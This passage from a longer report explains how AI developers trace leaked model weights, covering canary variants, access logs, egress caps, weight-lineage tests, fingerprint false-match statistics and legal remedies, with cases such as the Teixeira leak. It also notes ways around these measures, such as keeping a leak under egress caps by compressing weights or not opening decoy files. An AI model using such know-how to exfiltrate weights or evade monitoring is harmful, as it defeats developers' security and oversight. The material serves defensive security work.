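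The match identified the copy within days but did not show how it had changed hands. The agency's lawyer told the judge that somebody might have picked it up from a desk. A court order then gave both organizations four days to identify everyone to whom they had given the list or access to it (Elections Alberta, *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors*, 2026). The Centurion Project said a third party had supplied its data. On December 1, Farrell's *Alberta’s elections agency calls for stricter voter list changes, more authority* (2026) reported that several investigations were still under way.

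A bill before Alberta's legislature would also make recipients liable if their copies leak. A developer could put a similar term in its contracts, and could then claim compensation by showing only whose copy leaked.

No developer is publicly known to have used canary variants to trace leaked weights. The closest case is Mistral's Miqu, but nothing in the company's statement, as VentureBeat quoted it, suggests that other early customers had received a different version. Developers may have used canary variants without disclosing it, since an announcement would alert future leakers.

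### What could differ in a model release

A developer has several differences to choose from, and they fail in different circumstances.

| What differs | How the developer recognizes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Compares the leaked weights with each version issued | Versions may differ in quality or safety |
| Number format | Checks how many bits each weight uses | Anyone can convert the file |
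| Quirk in answers | Asks the running model a question | Further training can remove it, and others can copy it |
| Accompanying files | Compares the text or settings | The leaker may post only the weights |
| Decoy file | Receives a report when somebody opens it | No report arrives from an isolated network |

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights that the developer saves partway through training. One customer could get the final checkpoint and another the one before it. To identify a leaked file, the developer measures its distance from each checkpoint, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. Suppose the two checkpoints are 1 unit apart and the leaker has fine-tuned a copy, moving its weights by 3 units in an unrelated direction. The leaked file is then 3 units from its source and √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, from the other checkpoint, so the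 source is still closer.

Giving groups weights in different number formats reliably identifies the source of a leak only if the higher-precision version leaks. Suppose one group receives 16-bit weights and another 4-bit weights. A leaked file with the full 16-bit values must have come from the first group, because nobody can restore the digits that rounding removed. A leaked 4-bit file could have come from either group, since the first could have rounded its own copy. If the developer used an unusual rounding method, the exact values might still identify the source.

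A quirk should be harmless and easy to test. One version might end every packing list with an umbrella, and another with a flashlight. The developer can then check for the quirk on a website that seems to run on a leaked copy. But recipients may be allowed to publish the model's answers, and another company could train its own model on them and reproduce the quirk. Finding the quirk is therefore a reason to investigate further and is not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

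Researchers have proposed less visible forms of this idea. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) assigns each user a secret set of test inputs on which only that user's copy gives the chosen answers. *From Compression to Accountability* (2026) similarly gives each user a slightly different version of a compressed training dataset. A model trained on a leaked version responds more strongly to that user's test examples than to other users'. Its experiments traced leaked datasets to individual users but did not test leaked weights. Both methods need secret tests, so they are closer to recipient marks than to canary variants.

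The files that accompany a model are the easiest to vary because the model itself stays the same. The instructions could describe a setting in slightly different words for each recipient, and Cobalt Strike's maker seems to have varied the spaces in its release notes in the same way. These differences help only if the leaker posts those files too.

#### Files that report when somebody opens them

A decoy file applies the idea of a *honeypot*, a resource set up to attract intruders. *InferD* (2026), which describes decoy AI servers, explains that because a honeypot has no real purpose, "any interaction becomes evidence".

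A developer could put a document called "internal pricing" in the folder with the weights. When somebody opens it, the document loads a tiny image from the developer's server, using a web address that is different in each recipient's copy. The server records which copy made the request, when, and from what network address. A weight file that holds only numbers can't contact a server when it is opened.

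An employee who opens the document at the office has done nothing wrong, and security software may open it automatically to scan it. A report from a network with no apparent connection to the recipient is suspicious, but the employee could be working from home. A careful leaker can avoid triggering a report by leaving the document out of the leak or opening it offline, so the absence of a report is no evidence that nobody leaked the copy.

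### One leak or several

If every recipient has a different version, one leak is enough to identify the source, but 64 recipients require 64 versions. The developer can use two versions at a time if it has several releases and divides the recipients differently for each one.

The developer numbers the recipients from 0 to 63 and writes each number as six binary digits. Recipient 25 is 011001. In the first round, everyone whose first digit is 0 gets version A and everyone whose first digit is 1 gets version B. The second round uses the second digit, and so on. If recipient 25 leaks every time, the versions that surface are A, B, B, A, A and B, which correspond to 011001. Each round halves the number of suspects, so six rounds reduce it from 64 to 1.

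This works in six rounds only if the source leaks every time, because a round without a leak does not narrow the list. The table shows results for 64 recipients and a source who leaks half of the releases at random.

| Versions per round | Rounds needed | Versions to prepare | Chance of a leak in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 25% |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 50% |

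The developer can repeat a round that produced no leak, but with two versions it would then need 12 rounds on average, or a year of monthly releases.

Two leakers can make the result point to someone who leaked nothing. Suppose recipient 25 leaks the first three releases and recipient 38, whose number is 100110, leaks the last three. The combined digits are 011110, which is recipient 30. The developer should therefore run one more round in which only recipient 30 gets version A and everyone else gets version B. If version B surfaces, somebody other than recipient 30 is leaking.

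The bigger problem with repeating leak tests on model weights is that each leak puts another usable model into the wrong hands. Repeated rounds make sense for bait of little value, such as a draft announcement or a planned release date, and can show which recipients are careless with information before the developer sends them any weights. With weights, the developer should aim to identify the source from the first leak. For instance, it could divide 64 recipients into eight groups of eight, then give each group a different checkpoint and each recipient within a group a different hidden code. If the code becomes unreadable, the checkpoint still narrows the suspects to eight.

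### Costs for the developer and its recipients

Each version with different weights or behavior needs its own evaluation. If the full quality and safety tests take three days, testing 64 variants one after another on the same machines takes 192 days. The developer could reduce this work by varying only the accompanying files or by using differences between versions that it needs anyway. For example, if some customers already receive an 8-bit model because their machines are smaller, recording who received which format takes almost no extra work.

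Recipients may also compare copies. They need no technical skill to notice that one customer's model scores two points lower on a standard test, and that customer may ask why. Once recipients know about a difference, a leaker can release a version that points to someone else. Pooling copies also threatens hidden codes, but a visible quirk is easier to imitate because the leaker needs only a description of how another recipient's model behaves, not the file itself.

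Safety evaluators are a special case because other people rely on their results. They should get the same weights and number format that the developer plans to release. If an earlier checkpoint refuses dangerous requests, the released one may not. A planted quirk can also waste evaluators' time, because they investigate unexplained behavior. The developer can still vary the accompanying files, or add a hidden code after testing that it does not affect the results.

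Secrecy can cause legal trouble as well. If a contract promises a particular model, a customer who receives an earlier checkpoint may have a claim for breach, especially if it performs worse. A ministry might treat a document that secretly contacts an outside server as an attack on its network. The contract can address both problems by stating that copies may differ for tracing purposes, limiting any loss of performance, and either permitting or excluding files that send reports. It does not have to describe the differences. A customer who knows that copies differ may look for the differences, but may also be more careful with its own copy.

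## Logging who received, opened and copied the weights

A recipient mark or a canary variant can show which recipient's copy leaked, but if 40 people there could read the file, the developer still has 40 suspects. An *access log* records who received, opened, copied or moved a file and when. It can shorten the list of suspects, but only if somebody set it up before the leak.

### What to record at each stage

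| Stage | What to record | Who should hold the record |
|---|---|---|
| Issue of a copy | Checksum, codeword, recipient, date, who approved it | Developer |
| Release of the decryption key | Which key, which machine, time | Developer |
| Each read | Account, machine, program, amount read, time | Recipient, with a copy to the developer |
| Outgoing traffic | Amount sent, destination, time | Recipient, with a copy to the developer |
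| Onward transfer | New holder, new checksum, who approved it | Developer |
| Deletion | Checksum, machines and backups erased, date, who did it | Recipient, with a signed statement to the developer |

The checksum links these entries. Quantizing a file changes its checksum, so a recipient that converts its copy has to log the result as a new file. Otherwise the log can't be used to trace copies past the first conversion.

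Suppose a hospital receives its copy on March 3 and the model appears online on June 14. Only reads between those dates could have been the source of the leak. If the log shows that six accounts read the whole file in that time, and four of them belong to servers loading the model, the developer has two accounts left to investigate.

RAND (2024), an American research organization, interviewed about 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and proposed five levels of security, each adding to the one below. The first should stop amateurs and the fifth the most capable states. The demands on logging grow with the level:

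- At level 1, the developer records which account accessed the weights and when.
- At level 2, it records every sensitive interaction in storage that accepts new entries but allows no edits. It also blocks stray copies on its network or searches for them regularly.
- At level 3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, and at most 20 people can make one.
- At level 4, hardware prevents anyone from editing the logs, and software raises an alert for any traffic that does not fit a known pattern.

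A central log covers only the files it tracks, so it is important to search for stray copies. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND does not allow this at level 2 or above.

### Encrypted delivery and protected hardware

A developer can encrypt each recipient's copy with a different key and send the key separately. Someone who intercepts the file can't read it without the key. If an encrypted file turns up in the wrong place, the developer can identify its intended recipient, because only that recipient's key opens it. But once recipients decrypt their files, the copies are identical and anyone can open them without a key. The developer's log has only one entry for each recipient, from the day it sent the key.

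Protected hardware must prove what hardware and software it is running before it gets the decryption key, and this process can produce a log entry each time a machine loads the model. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), the proof also covers the key that secures the machine's network connection, so the owner of a small add-on to a model's weights can be sure the add-on's decryption key goes to the protected machine. The machine then decrypts the add-on and runs the whole model inside its protected area.

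A developer using this method for a full set of weights would learn which machine requested the key and when. If the machine keeps the key only in its working memory, it has to request the key again after every restart.

The hardware can also confirm which weights file a machine loaded. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the protected machine signs a statement containing a checksum of the weights it ran and a number used only once, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one. To save time, it computes the checksum only once, at startup. If each recipient's file is marked differently, the checksums also differ, and the statement would show whose copy the machine had loaded.

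Neither kind of evidence shows what left the machine. RAND therefore asks that the protected area run only audited code that can output nothing but the model's answers. It also asks for protection against physical attack, which graphics chips with this feature did not offer in 2024. That gap matters most when the suspected recipient owns the server room. Someone could also forge the evidence by extracting a chip's signing key, a risk Pogorelec noted. The developer's log would then list a machine that had never requested the decryption key.

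*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) goes further by proposing licenses that tie weights to one device so that nobody can move them to another. The paper calls the idea novel, so developers can't yet count on it.

### What a copy looks like in the log

The size of a weight file in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. The file for a model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each is one terabyte. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours.

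| Model | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| 70 billion parameters, 8 bits | 70 GB | 9 minutes | 56 seconds |
| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 28 seconds |

Copying the weights is hard to spot from the amount of data read, because servers also have to read the weights to run the model. Suppose a cloud host runs a one-terabyte model on 20 servers, each of which restarts once a week and loads the full file. The log shows 20 terabytes of reads in a normal week and 21 in a week when somebody also copies the file. An extra restart after a fault would also add a terabyte, as would a backup or a checksum to verify that the file is undamaged, which requires reading every byte.

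The amount read is therefore a poor signal. The account, program and destination are better signals, because a server loading the model reads the weights into its own memory, while a person copying them writes them to a disk or another machine.

Traffic leaving the building is easier to interpret. A service that writes a million 3-kilobyte answers a day sends out about 3 gigabytes. The one-terabyte model equals about 333 days of that traffic, and the 35-gigabyte model equals about 12 days. The comparison works only if the model's machines have their own connection. If they share one with a nightly backup of 500 gigabytes, the smaller model adds only 7% to that night's total.

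A developer can also cap outgoing traffic (*egress limiting*). *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its connections. Anthropic uses egress limiting, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which also recommends that every message leaving a server match a request that came in.

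At level 4, RAND suggests limiting all the traffic that leaves the protected machines in a year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For the one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes, or some 46,000 answers a day. That would probably be enough for a ministry, but a service with a million answers a day would need more than twenty times as much. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over whether such caps work and how much they hinder legitimate users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial solution. Ordinary text compresses far better than weights do, so a developer could compress the answers before they leave and set a lower cap.

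Caps and alarms must also allow for thieves who take less than the full file. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its stored size, because a version stored with fewer bits, or only part of some models, may still work well. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) supports this, finding that compressed weights can be stolen faster, leaving the defender less time to notice.

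The totals must also cover all accounts together. In RAND's example, up to perhaps 50 researcher accounts may each take out one gigabyte a month. If 100 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model are enough to be useful, one account would need more than eight years to remove them, but 50 accounts acting together would need two months.

Traffic monitoring does not record weights that somebody carries out of the building on a disk. To detect or prevent this, the developer depends on visitor logs, searches and rules about which devices people may bring in.

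### Access records in the Teixeira case

Access logs can add evidence in a leak investigation, as a 2023 US case shows. Photographs of secret military documents had spread from a private Discord server. *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint* (Lueckenhoff, 2023) sets out the FBI's evidence against Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard.

On April 10, the FBI interviewed a user who had reposted some of the material. The user said that the server's administrator had posted it first. The administrator went by "Jack", seemed to live in Massachusetts and claimed to serve in the Air National Guard, according to the user. Two days later, Discord gave the FBI the administrator's billing name, Jack Teixeira, and a billing address that matched the one on his employment paperwork. Agents arrested him the next day.

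Government logs supported the identification of Teixeira. One agency's records showed that he had opened one of the leaked documents in February 2023, about a day before the other user reposted its contents. A second agency's records showed that he had searched classified reporting for the word "leak" on April 6, around the time of the first press reports. He pleaded guilty in 2024.

Discord's records identified the account holder. The document log alone might have left many suspects, since other people with the same clearance could have opened the same file, and the affidavit doesn't say how many did. A log narrows the list much further when several documents leak. Suppose 5,000 people have access and one in ten opens any given document. One leaked document leaves about 500 suspects, but if five leak, on average only 0.05 innocent people will have opened them all by chance. The real number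 would be higher, because colleagues read the same things. A weight leak usually involves a single file, so the developer can't narrow the list this way.

Some of the conduct left no trace in the logs. The reposting user said the administrator had first typed out documents at work, then grew worried about being discovered and took them home to photograph. The clearest early warning came from Teixeira's superiors, who had already admonished him for taking notes on top secret information, as WBUR's *Mass. airman accused in leak case was previously caught accessing classified documents* (2023) reported.

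The search records may also have been incomplete. An audit of Teixeira's searches found results only as far back as February 26, 2022, although he had held his clearance since 2021, according to an FBI filing quoted in emptywheel's *Jack Teixeira Prioritized Deleting Logs from February 2022* (2023). It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the system had discarded older entries or he had made no earlier searches.

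### How logs fail

Logs record accounts, which several people may share. If six administrators use the same "admin" login, any of them could be behind an entry under that name. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to restrict the sharing of devices and accounts. RAND's security levels prohibit such sharing from level 1 up.

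Personal accounts also fail to identify the user when an outsider logs in with one. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that a group reached the model by using a contractor's credentials and guessing its web address. Weights on a vendor's machines would have the same weakness, because a monitoring system would treat a valid login at a valid address as ordinary work.

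Bloomberg reported on April 21 that the group had used Mythos regularly since the day of the announcement. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. That wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company learned of the problem from outside rather than from its own logs. About 40 companies had access to the model, and the security executive David Lindner estimated that this meant thousands of people. A developer could look for accounts that are active in two places at once or that reach systems their owners aren't assigned to.

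Many logs also disappear too soon. The crash file in the leaked Windows source code was two and a half years older than the leak, so a partner that kept its logs for 90 days would no longer have had the relevant entries. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the same EU code, warns that information about the run-up to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of it. Keeping logs for longer takes little storage, since a thousand entries a day at 500 bytes each come to less than two gigabytes in ten years. It is sensible to keep them for as long as any copy of the weights exists, plus several years.

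A log kept by the partner under suspicion may be unreliable, because an administrator who can copy the weights can often delete the record of the copying. In the Teixeira case, the logs came from agencies separate from the unit where he worked. A developer can get a similar safeguard by having the partner's machines send each log entry to the developer immediately.

If the log entries are confidential, the partner can send the developer only checksums. Each entry includes a checksum of the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every checksum that follows. The partner sends the latest checksum every night. If the partner later changes an entry from an earlier day, the log will no longer match the checksums the developer already has. This method can't detect an event that the partner's system never recorded.

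A log covers only events on the system that keeps it. A cloud host can record that it sent a copy of the weights to a hospital, but not what the hospital's maintenance contractor did with that copy.

### What contracts and audits can repair

At RAND's security level 3, no third-party service has access to the weights, and level 4 calls for a clear policy that third parties never get access. A developer that gives a copy to a cloud host can't meet these rules as written, although RAND counts deployment at a separate organization among the settings that need protection. Its closest rule for such partners is another level 3 requirement, that any supplier able to reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer.

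RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the framework from weights to technical know-how, suggests that most leading developers may already take the measures at the lower levels. Their partners may not, so the contract has to spell out what the developer needs:

- Every person with access has a personal account, and the partner tells the developer when somebody joins or leaves.
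- The partner sends log entries or their checksums to the developer daily, and keeps the full log for an agreed number of years.
- The partner does not pass the file on. If a supplier needs a copy, the developer issues a new one with its own codeword and puts the supplier under the same terms.
- After a suspected leak, the partner reports it within a day or two, stops all automatic deletion of logs, and lets an independent examiner see them.
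- At the end of the contract, the partner erases every copy, including backups, and a named person signs a statement saying so.

The third term is the most useful for tracing, because it adds an entry to the developer's own records where the log would otherwise have a gap. The last is the weakest, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists. A deletion statement mainly shows who is responsible if another copy turns up later. With protected hardware, the developer can also refuse any further requests for the key.

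Audits can test whether the logs work before anyone needs them. The auditor makes harmless test reads and copies without telling the partner when, then checks whether each one appears in the log with the right account, machine and size. If the system misses one read in ten, 20 tests have an 88% chance of exposing the fault. RAND recommends a tougher version at level 4, in which a team starts from the machine that holds the weights and tries to get information out.

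An audit can't recover entries that nobody recorded, and a partner may behave well only while the auditor is there. But the contract can require the partner to pay an agreed sum whenever it can't produce its logs, so that it has less to gain by losing them.

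## From a matching mark to a named source

A well-prepared developer may recover the codeword from a leaked copy within hours. It then has to rule out the other ways that codeword could have got into the file, which can take weeks. An investigation has eight steps:

1. Preserve the leaked file and a record of where it appeared.
2. Confirm that it is the developer's model.
3. Read the mark.
4. Calculate how likely a false match is.
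5. Check whether several recipients pooled their copies.
6. Compare the result with the access logs.
7. Show the recipient the evidence and hear its answer.
8. Decide what to do.

Reading the mark before consulting the logs keeps suspicions raised by the logs from influencing the reading. An investigator who already suspects recipient 31 may read an unclear symbol as the one in recipient 31's mark.

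### Preserving the evidence

The uploader or the hosting site may remove a leaked file at any time. The developer should download the file and everything posted with it, calculate the file's checksum at once and record it with the date. It should then test only copies, so that anyone can confirm later that the original has not changed. It should also save the web page, including the uploader's account name, the upload time and any comments.

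The hosting site may have the uploader's email and network addresses. The developer should ask the site to keep those records before requesting the file's removal, because deleting an account could also delete its history. If the leaked copy runs behind a commercial service, the developer should record every prompt and answer and when each was sent, since the operator could switch to another model the next day.

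The recipients hold evidence too. If the developer asks all of them to stop deleting logs, it doesn't reveal which one it suspects.

### Confirming that the model is the developer's

A readable recipient mark also shows that the file is the developer's model. But a leaked file may have no mark, because somebody removed it or copied the model from an unmarked file inside the company. A *weight-lineage test* can still show whether two models share an origin.

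Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, describe a test that needs only the two weight files. A language model is a stack of blocks, and each block adds a correction to the list of numbers passing through it. The block calculates this correction with an input table and an output table of weights. Multiplying the two tables gives a square table, *M*. Training tends to concentrate *M* along its diagonal in every model of this kind, even unrelated ones, so Thakur and Khoury subtract that shared part:

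*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) × *I*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal of *M*, *d* is the number of rows, and *I* is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If *M* has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 5), its diagonal adds up to 8, so the test subtracts 8/2 = 4 from each diagonal number and leaves (−1, 1) and (0, 1). It then measures how similar these remainders are in corresponding blocks of the two models and averages the results. Identical models score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

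Thakur and Khoury compared Meta's Llama 2 7B with ten public models with the same layout. Two fine-tuned versions scored 0.995 and 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336. None of the seven independently trained models scored above 0.0004. In tests on smaller models, a model trained from scratch to imitate another's answers also scored close to zero. The test can therefore distinguish a rival that copied the weights from one that only copied the model's behavior.

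A lineage score can't show whose copy leaked. Every recipient's copy descends from the same original, so all of them would score close to 1 against the leaked file. Shuffling the neurons within a block is one way to write a recipient mark, but it doesn't change the score. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also looks for family relationships between models, using signatures in their weights.

A high score doesn't show which model came first, either. If the developer built its restricted model on a public one, as Mistral did with Miqu, a leaked file could score high because it descends from the public model. The developer should compare the file with both models.

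The test's formal guarantee against false alarms is weaker than the scores suggest. The test compares the suspect's score with those of *n* unrelated models, so it cannot guarantee a false-alarm probability below 1/(*n* + 1). With seven comparison models, that limit is 12.5%. Guaranteeing 1% would take 99 independently trained models with the same layout. The wide gap between the scores is more persuasive, but Thakur and Khoury warn that a score is not a legal determination and that investigators should combine it with release records and human review.

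Even without a mark, leaked weights can point to a recipient that changed its copy before the leak. Suppose a bank fine-tuned the model on its own documents. The developer can subtract the original weights from the leaked ones, and an independent examiner can compare the difference with the changes in the version the bank uses. A close match would link the leak to the bank's version.

### The chance of a false match

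The scheme of Liu and colleagues normally uses 16 positions with four symbols each. Suppose the developer gave 50 recipients codewords drawn with equal probability for every symbol, and the leaked codeword matches recipient 31's at 14 positions. An unrelated recipient could match that well in three ways:

- Exactly 14 positions match. There are 120 ways to choose the two that differ, and three wrong symbols for each, which makes 120 × 9 = 1,080 codewords.
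- Exactly 15 match, which makes 16 × 3 = 48 codewords.
- All 16 match, which is one codeword.

Only 1,129 of about 4.3 billion codewords would match this well, a probability of 2.6 in 10 million. The developer compared the leaked codeword with those of 49 other recipients, so the chance that at least one of them would match this well is about 1.3 in 100,000.

| Matching positions | Chance for one innocent recipient | Average number among 49 innocent recipients |
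|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 2.7% | 1.3 |
| 10 or more | 0.16% | 0.08 |
| 12 or more | 4 in 100,000 | 0.002 |
| 14 or more | 2.6 in 10 million | 0.000013 |

The developer should choose its threshold before any leak. If it accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming an innocent recipient, it needs 13 matches here.

These figures are wrong for Tardos codes, in which some symbols are common and others rare. With the probabilities that Liu and colleagues use for their Tardos-style codebook, two recipients share a symbol at half the positions on average, not a quarter. The chance that an innocent recipient matches at least 14 positions rises to 137 in 65,536, or about 0.2%. Among 49 such recipients, the chance that at least one does is about 10%, so 14 matches are weak evidence with this codebook.

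For a codebook of this kind, the developer can use Tardos scores or run a simulation. To simulate, it draws codewords for a million imaginary recipients from the same secret probabilities and counts how many fit the leaked codeword as well as the suspect's does. If none do, the chance that a given innocent recipient would fit that well is probably below 3 in a million, and the chance that any of 49 would is probably below about 1.5 in 10,000.

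All these calculations assume that the leaked file came from one copy. If the mark suggests that several copies were combined, the developer has to test groups of recipients. Fifty recipients form 1,225 pairs, so there are many more chances for a coincidental match. The developer should then name only a recipient who belongs to every group that fits the mark.

### When the developer can only ask questions

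A service that hides its weights may still give the secret answers that the developer trained into a copy. Nasery and colleagues calculated how often a model that was never marked would do so by luck. If the developer chose each answer from *k* candidates, an unmarked model should give at most *M*/*k* secret answers to *M* questions on average. The probability that it gives *m* or more, when *m* is above that average, is at most

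exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

With 100 questions and three candidates, about 33 answers would match by chance. The table compares the bound with an exact calculation for a model that has a one-in-three chance of matching on each question.

| Secret answers out of 100 | Bound | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.39% | 0.04% |
| 60 | 7 in 10 million | 4 in 100 million |

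Fine-tuning or merging can reduce a copy's score from 60 to 45. A score of 45 is a reason to investigate further, but not to accuse anyone. If an unmarked model has a 1.0% chance of reaching 45 on any one list of questions, and the developer tests it on a separate list for each of 50 recipients, it will reach 45 on at least one list about 40% of the time.

More questions can turn the hint into strong evidence, if the developer has enough unused ones. If the service gives 450 secret answers to 1,000 questions, the share is still 45%, but the bound falls to about 1.5 in a trillion.

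Even a very small probability here shows only that the model is marked, not whose copy it is. In the scheme of Nasery and colleagues, each copy is trained on a random 24.3% of the question-answer pairs. Suppose the developer asks 100 questions from recipient 31's list, but the service is running recipient 12's copy. That copy was trained on about 24 of the answers and could guess up to a third of the other 76, so it might answer about 50 correctly. It would then score 60 or more about 2% of the time.

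Nasery and colleagues found that most unmarked models had less than a one-in-ten chance of giving a secret answer. The developer should still ask the model questions from other recipients' lists, because recipient 31's copy should give many more secret answers on its own list than on the others.

### Why a tiny probability does not prove guilt

The false-match calculation covers only coincidence. A codeword can point to recipient 31 for other reasons:

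- An intruder stole recipient 31's copy.
- Recipient 31 gave it to a contractor, who leaked it.
- Somebody swapped two deliveries or made a mistake in the codebook.
- Somebody at the developer leaked recipient 31's copy, or made a new one.

Suppose the codebook lists the wrong codeword for one delivery in 500. That error rate is about 150 times the 1.3 in 100,000 chance of a coincidental match. A longer codeword would make a coincidental match even less likely but would not reduce mislabeling, so the developer would gain more from checking its records.

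A perfect match would not rule out theft either. In *Anonymous Fingerprinting*, Pfitzmann and Waidner (1997) designed marks that could prove to outsiders whose copy had leaked, but they noted that a real trial would still have to consider whether someone had stolen the data from an honest buyer. The mark on a leaked copy of *The Hateful Eight* led to a disc that its intended recipient said he had never touched.

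### How a developer could frame a recipient

In the marking schemes of Liu, Luan and Nasery and their colleagues, the developer makes every copy. The developer, or any employee with the right access, can therefore make recipient 31's copy again and post it online. Pfitzmann and Waidner call such schemes *symmetric*. They point out that the seller, here the developer, can't use a leaked copy to convince a third party that the buyer leaked it, because the seller could have made that copy.

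A dishonest developer may not even need to make a copy to frame an innocent recipient. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) shows how. The scores depend on secret probabilities that only the developer knows, so after a leak the developer can replace some of them with new random ones until the innocent recipient's score passes the threshold.

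Charpentier and colleagues give an example with 1,000 two-symbol positions and three colluders, who took each symbol at random from one of their copies. An innocent recipient agrees with the leaked codeword at about three-quarters of the positions. A replaced probability adds about 2.16 points to that recipient's score on average where the symbols agree and subtracts about 2.16 where they differ, so each change gains 2.16 × (3/4 − 1/4), or 1.08 points, on average. The colluders score about 212 points on average, so changing about 200 of the 1,000 probabilities gives the innocent recipient a similar score.

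A judge who examined the new probabilities would find nothing wrong, because they follow the published distribution. The developer could also alter the other recipients' codebook entries to match. The judge could detect the fraud only by examining another recipient's actual copy.

#### Sealing the codebook

The simplest protection is to put the evidence on record before the first delivery. The developer gives a third party a sealed file with the codebook, the secret probabilities, the reading program and the threshold, and adds a sealed entry for each later delivery. Alternatively, the developer can add a long random string to the file, so that nobody can guess the contents, and publish a dated checksum. If the developer later changes even one probability, the checksum will no longer match.

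The date also helps against outsiders. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) explains that forging a mark requires access to the model, so the forger's dated record will be later than the owner's. The scheme in *FIT-Print* (2025) also depends on a trusted institution that registers marks with a date. No such institution existed when the paper appeared, but the paper suggests that patent and copyright offices or AI regulators could fill the role. Until one does, a developer could use a notary or a law firm.

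Secret questions need similar protection, because a dishonest developer could look for questions that an innocent company's model happens to answer "correctly". Nasery and colleagues suggest using the question and a secret key to calculate which of the candidate answers to use. Once the developer has sealed the key, it can't choose the answers to suit a suspect.

Xiong and colleagues go further. In their scheme, a registration authority issues the key and holds the questions, and only a judge runs the test. This also hides the questions from the opposing side.

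Sealing prevents the developer from changing the rules after a leak, but the developer could still make recipient 31's copy and post it. The developer can reduce this risk by dividing the work so that one person holds the original weights, another holds the codebook, and nobody can build a marked copy alone. Each recipient should also sign for the checksum of the file it received.

#### Copies the developer never sees

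In 1996, cryptographers proposed a more complete remedy called *asymmetric fingerprinting*. The recipient contributes a secret to its own mark, and the developer never sees the finished copy. If the developer later finds that copy online, it can extract a proof it could not have fabricated.

In the version by Pfitzmann and Waidner, the buyer digitally signs a description of the purchase. The signature goes into the copy without the seller being able to read it, and the buyer proves that it is valid without revealing it. Only the buyer can produce that signature, so finding it in a leaked copy shows that the copy was the buyer's, though someone could have stolen it from the buyer.

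Tardos codes need a different approach because the symbols must follow the developer's secret probabilities. Charpentier and colleagues let the recipient draw each symbol from a set of encrypted cards. Suppose 70% of recipients should get symbol 1 at some position. The developer puts ten cards on a public record that nobody can alter, seven with a 1 and three with a 0. The recipient picks one without seeing its symbol, and the developer helps decrypt it without learning which card it was. The recipient's symbol then has the right probability, and the developer doesn't know what it is.

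So that the developer can find suspects, each recipient reveals part of its codeword after the draw, without learning which positions it has revealed. The developer uses that part to make a list of suspects for a judge.

These protocols are hard to apply to model weights. Charpentier and colleagues suggest inserting the hidden symbols by computing on encrypted data, which would be slow for billions of weights. Pfitzmann and Waidner saw their constructions mainly as proof that such schemes were possible. For now, a sealed codebook, divided duties and signed receipts are more practical.

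### What the developer can do with the finding

Different actions need different evidence.

| Action | What the developer should have first |
|---|---|
| Ask all recipients to keep their records | A leaked file |
| Pause deliveries to one recipient | A match above the threshold and a contract that allows a pause |
| Claim under a contract that makes recipients liable for leaks of their copies | Proof of whose copy leaked |
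| Sue a recipient for disclosing a trade secret | Evidence that the recipient probably disclosed it |
| Name the recipient publicly | Independent confirmation and the recipient's answer |

Contracts are the most useful tool because the developer can write them with tracing in mind. A contract can make recipients liable for leaks of their copies, even leaks caused by an intruder. It can also name an independent examiner, describe the test and set its threshold, which leaves less to dispute later. A fair contract gives the recipient the examiner's report, a few weeks to reply and the right to a second examination before the developer says anything in public.

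Trade-secret law covers some cases that a contract does not, such as theft by someone who has no agreement with the developer. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a secret sue someone who obtained it by improper means or disclosed it in breach of a duty. The owner must show that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret and that the information is valuable because other people don't have it. The EU's trade secrets directive, also from 2016, sets similar conditions. Recipient marks, logs and confidentiality terms help show that the developer took reasonable measures, even if they never identify a leaker.

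A US court can order a defendant to stop using or sharing the weights and to pay for the damage. If the conduct was willful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition. If an intruder stole a recipient's copy, the recipient has not necessarily disclosed anything, so a claim against it would normally be based on the security terms in the contract. People who download the weights later are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that somebody had obtained or disclosed the weights wrongfully. Widespread publication can end the legal protection, so the developer has to act quickly.

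The developer can also get evidence through a lawsuit by asking a court to order the recipient or the hosting site to hand over records. In England, a court can order a company that was innocently involved in someone else's wrongdoing to reveal who was responsible.

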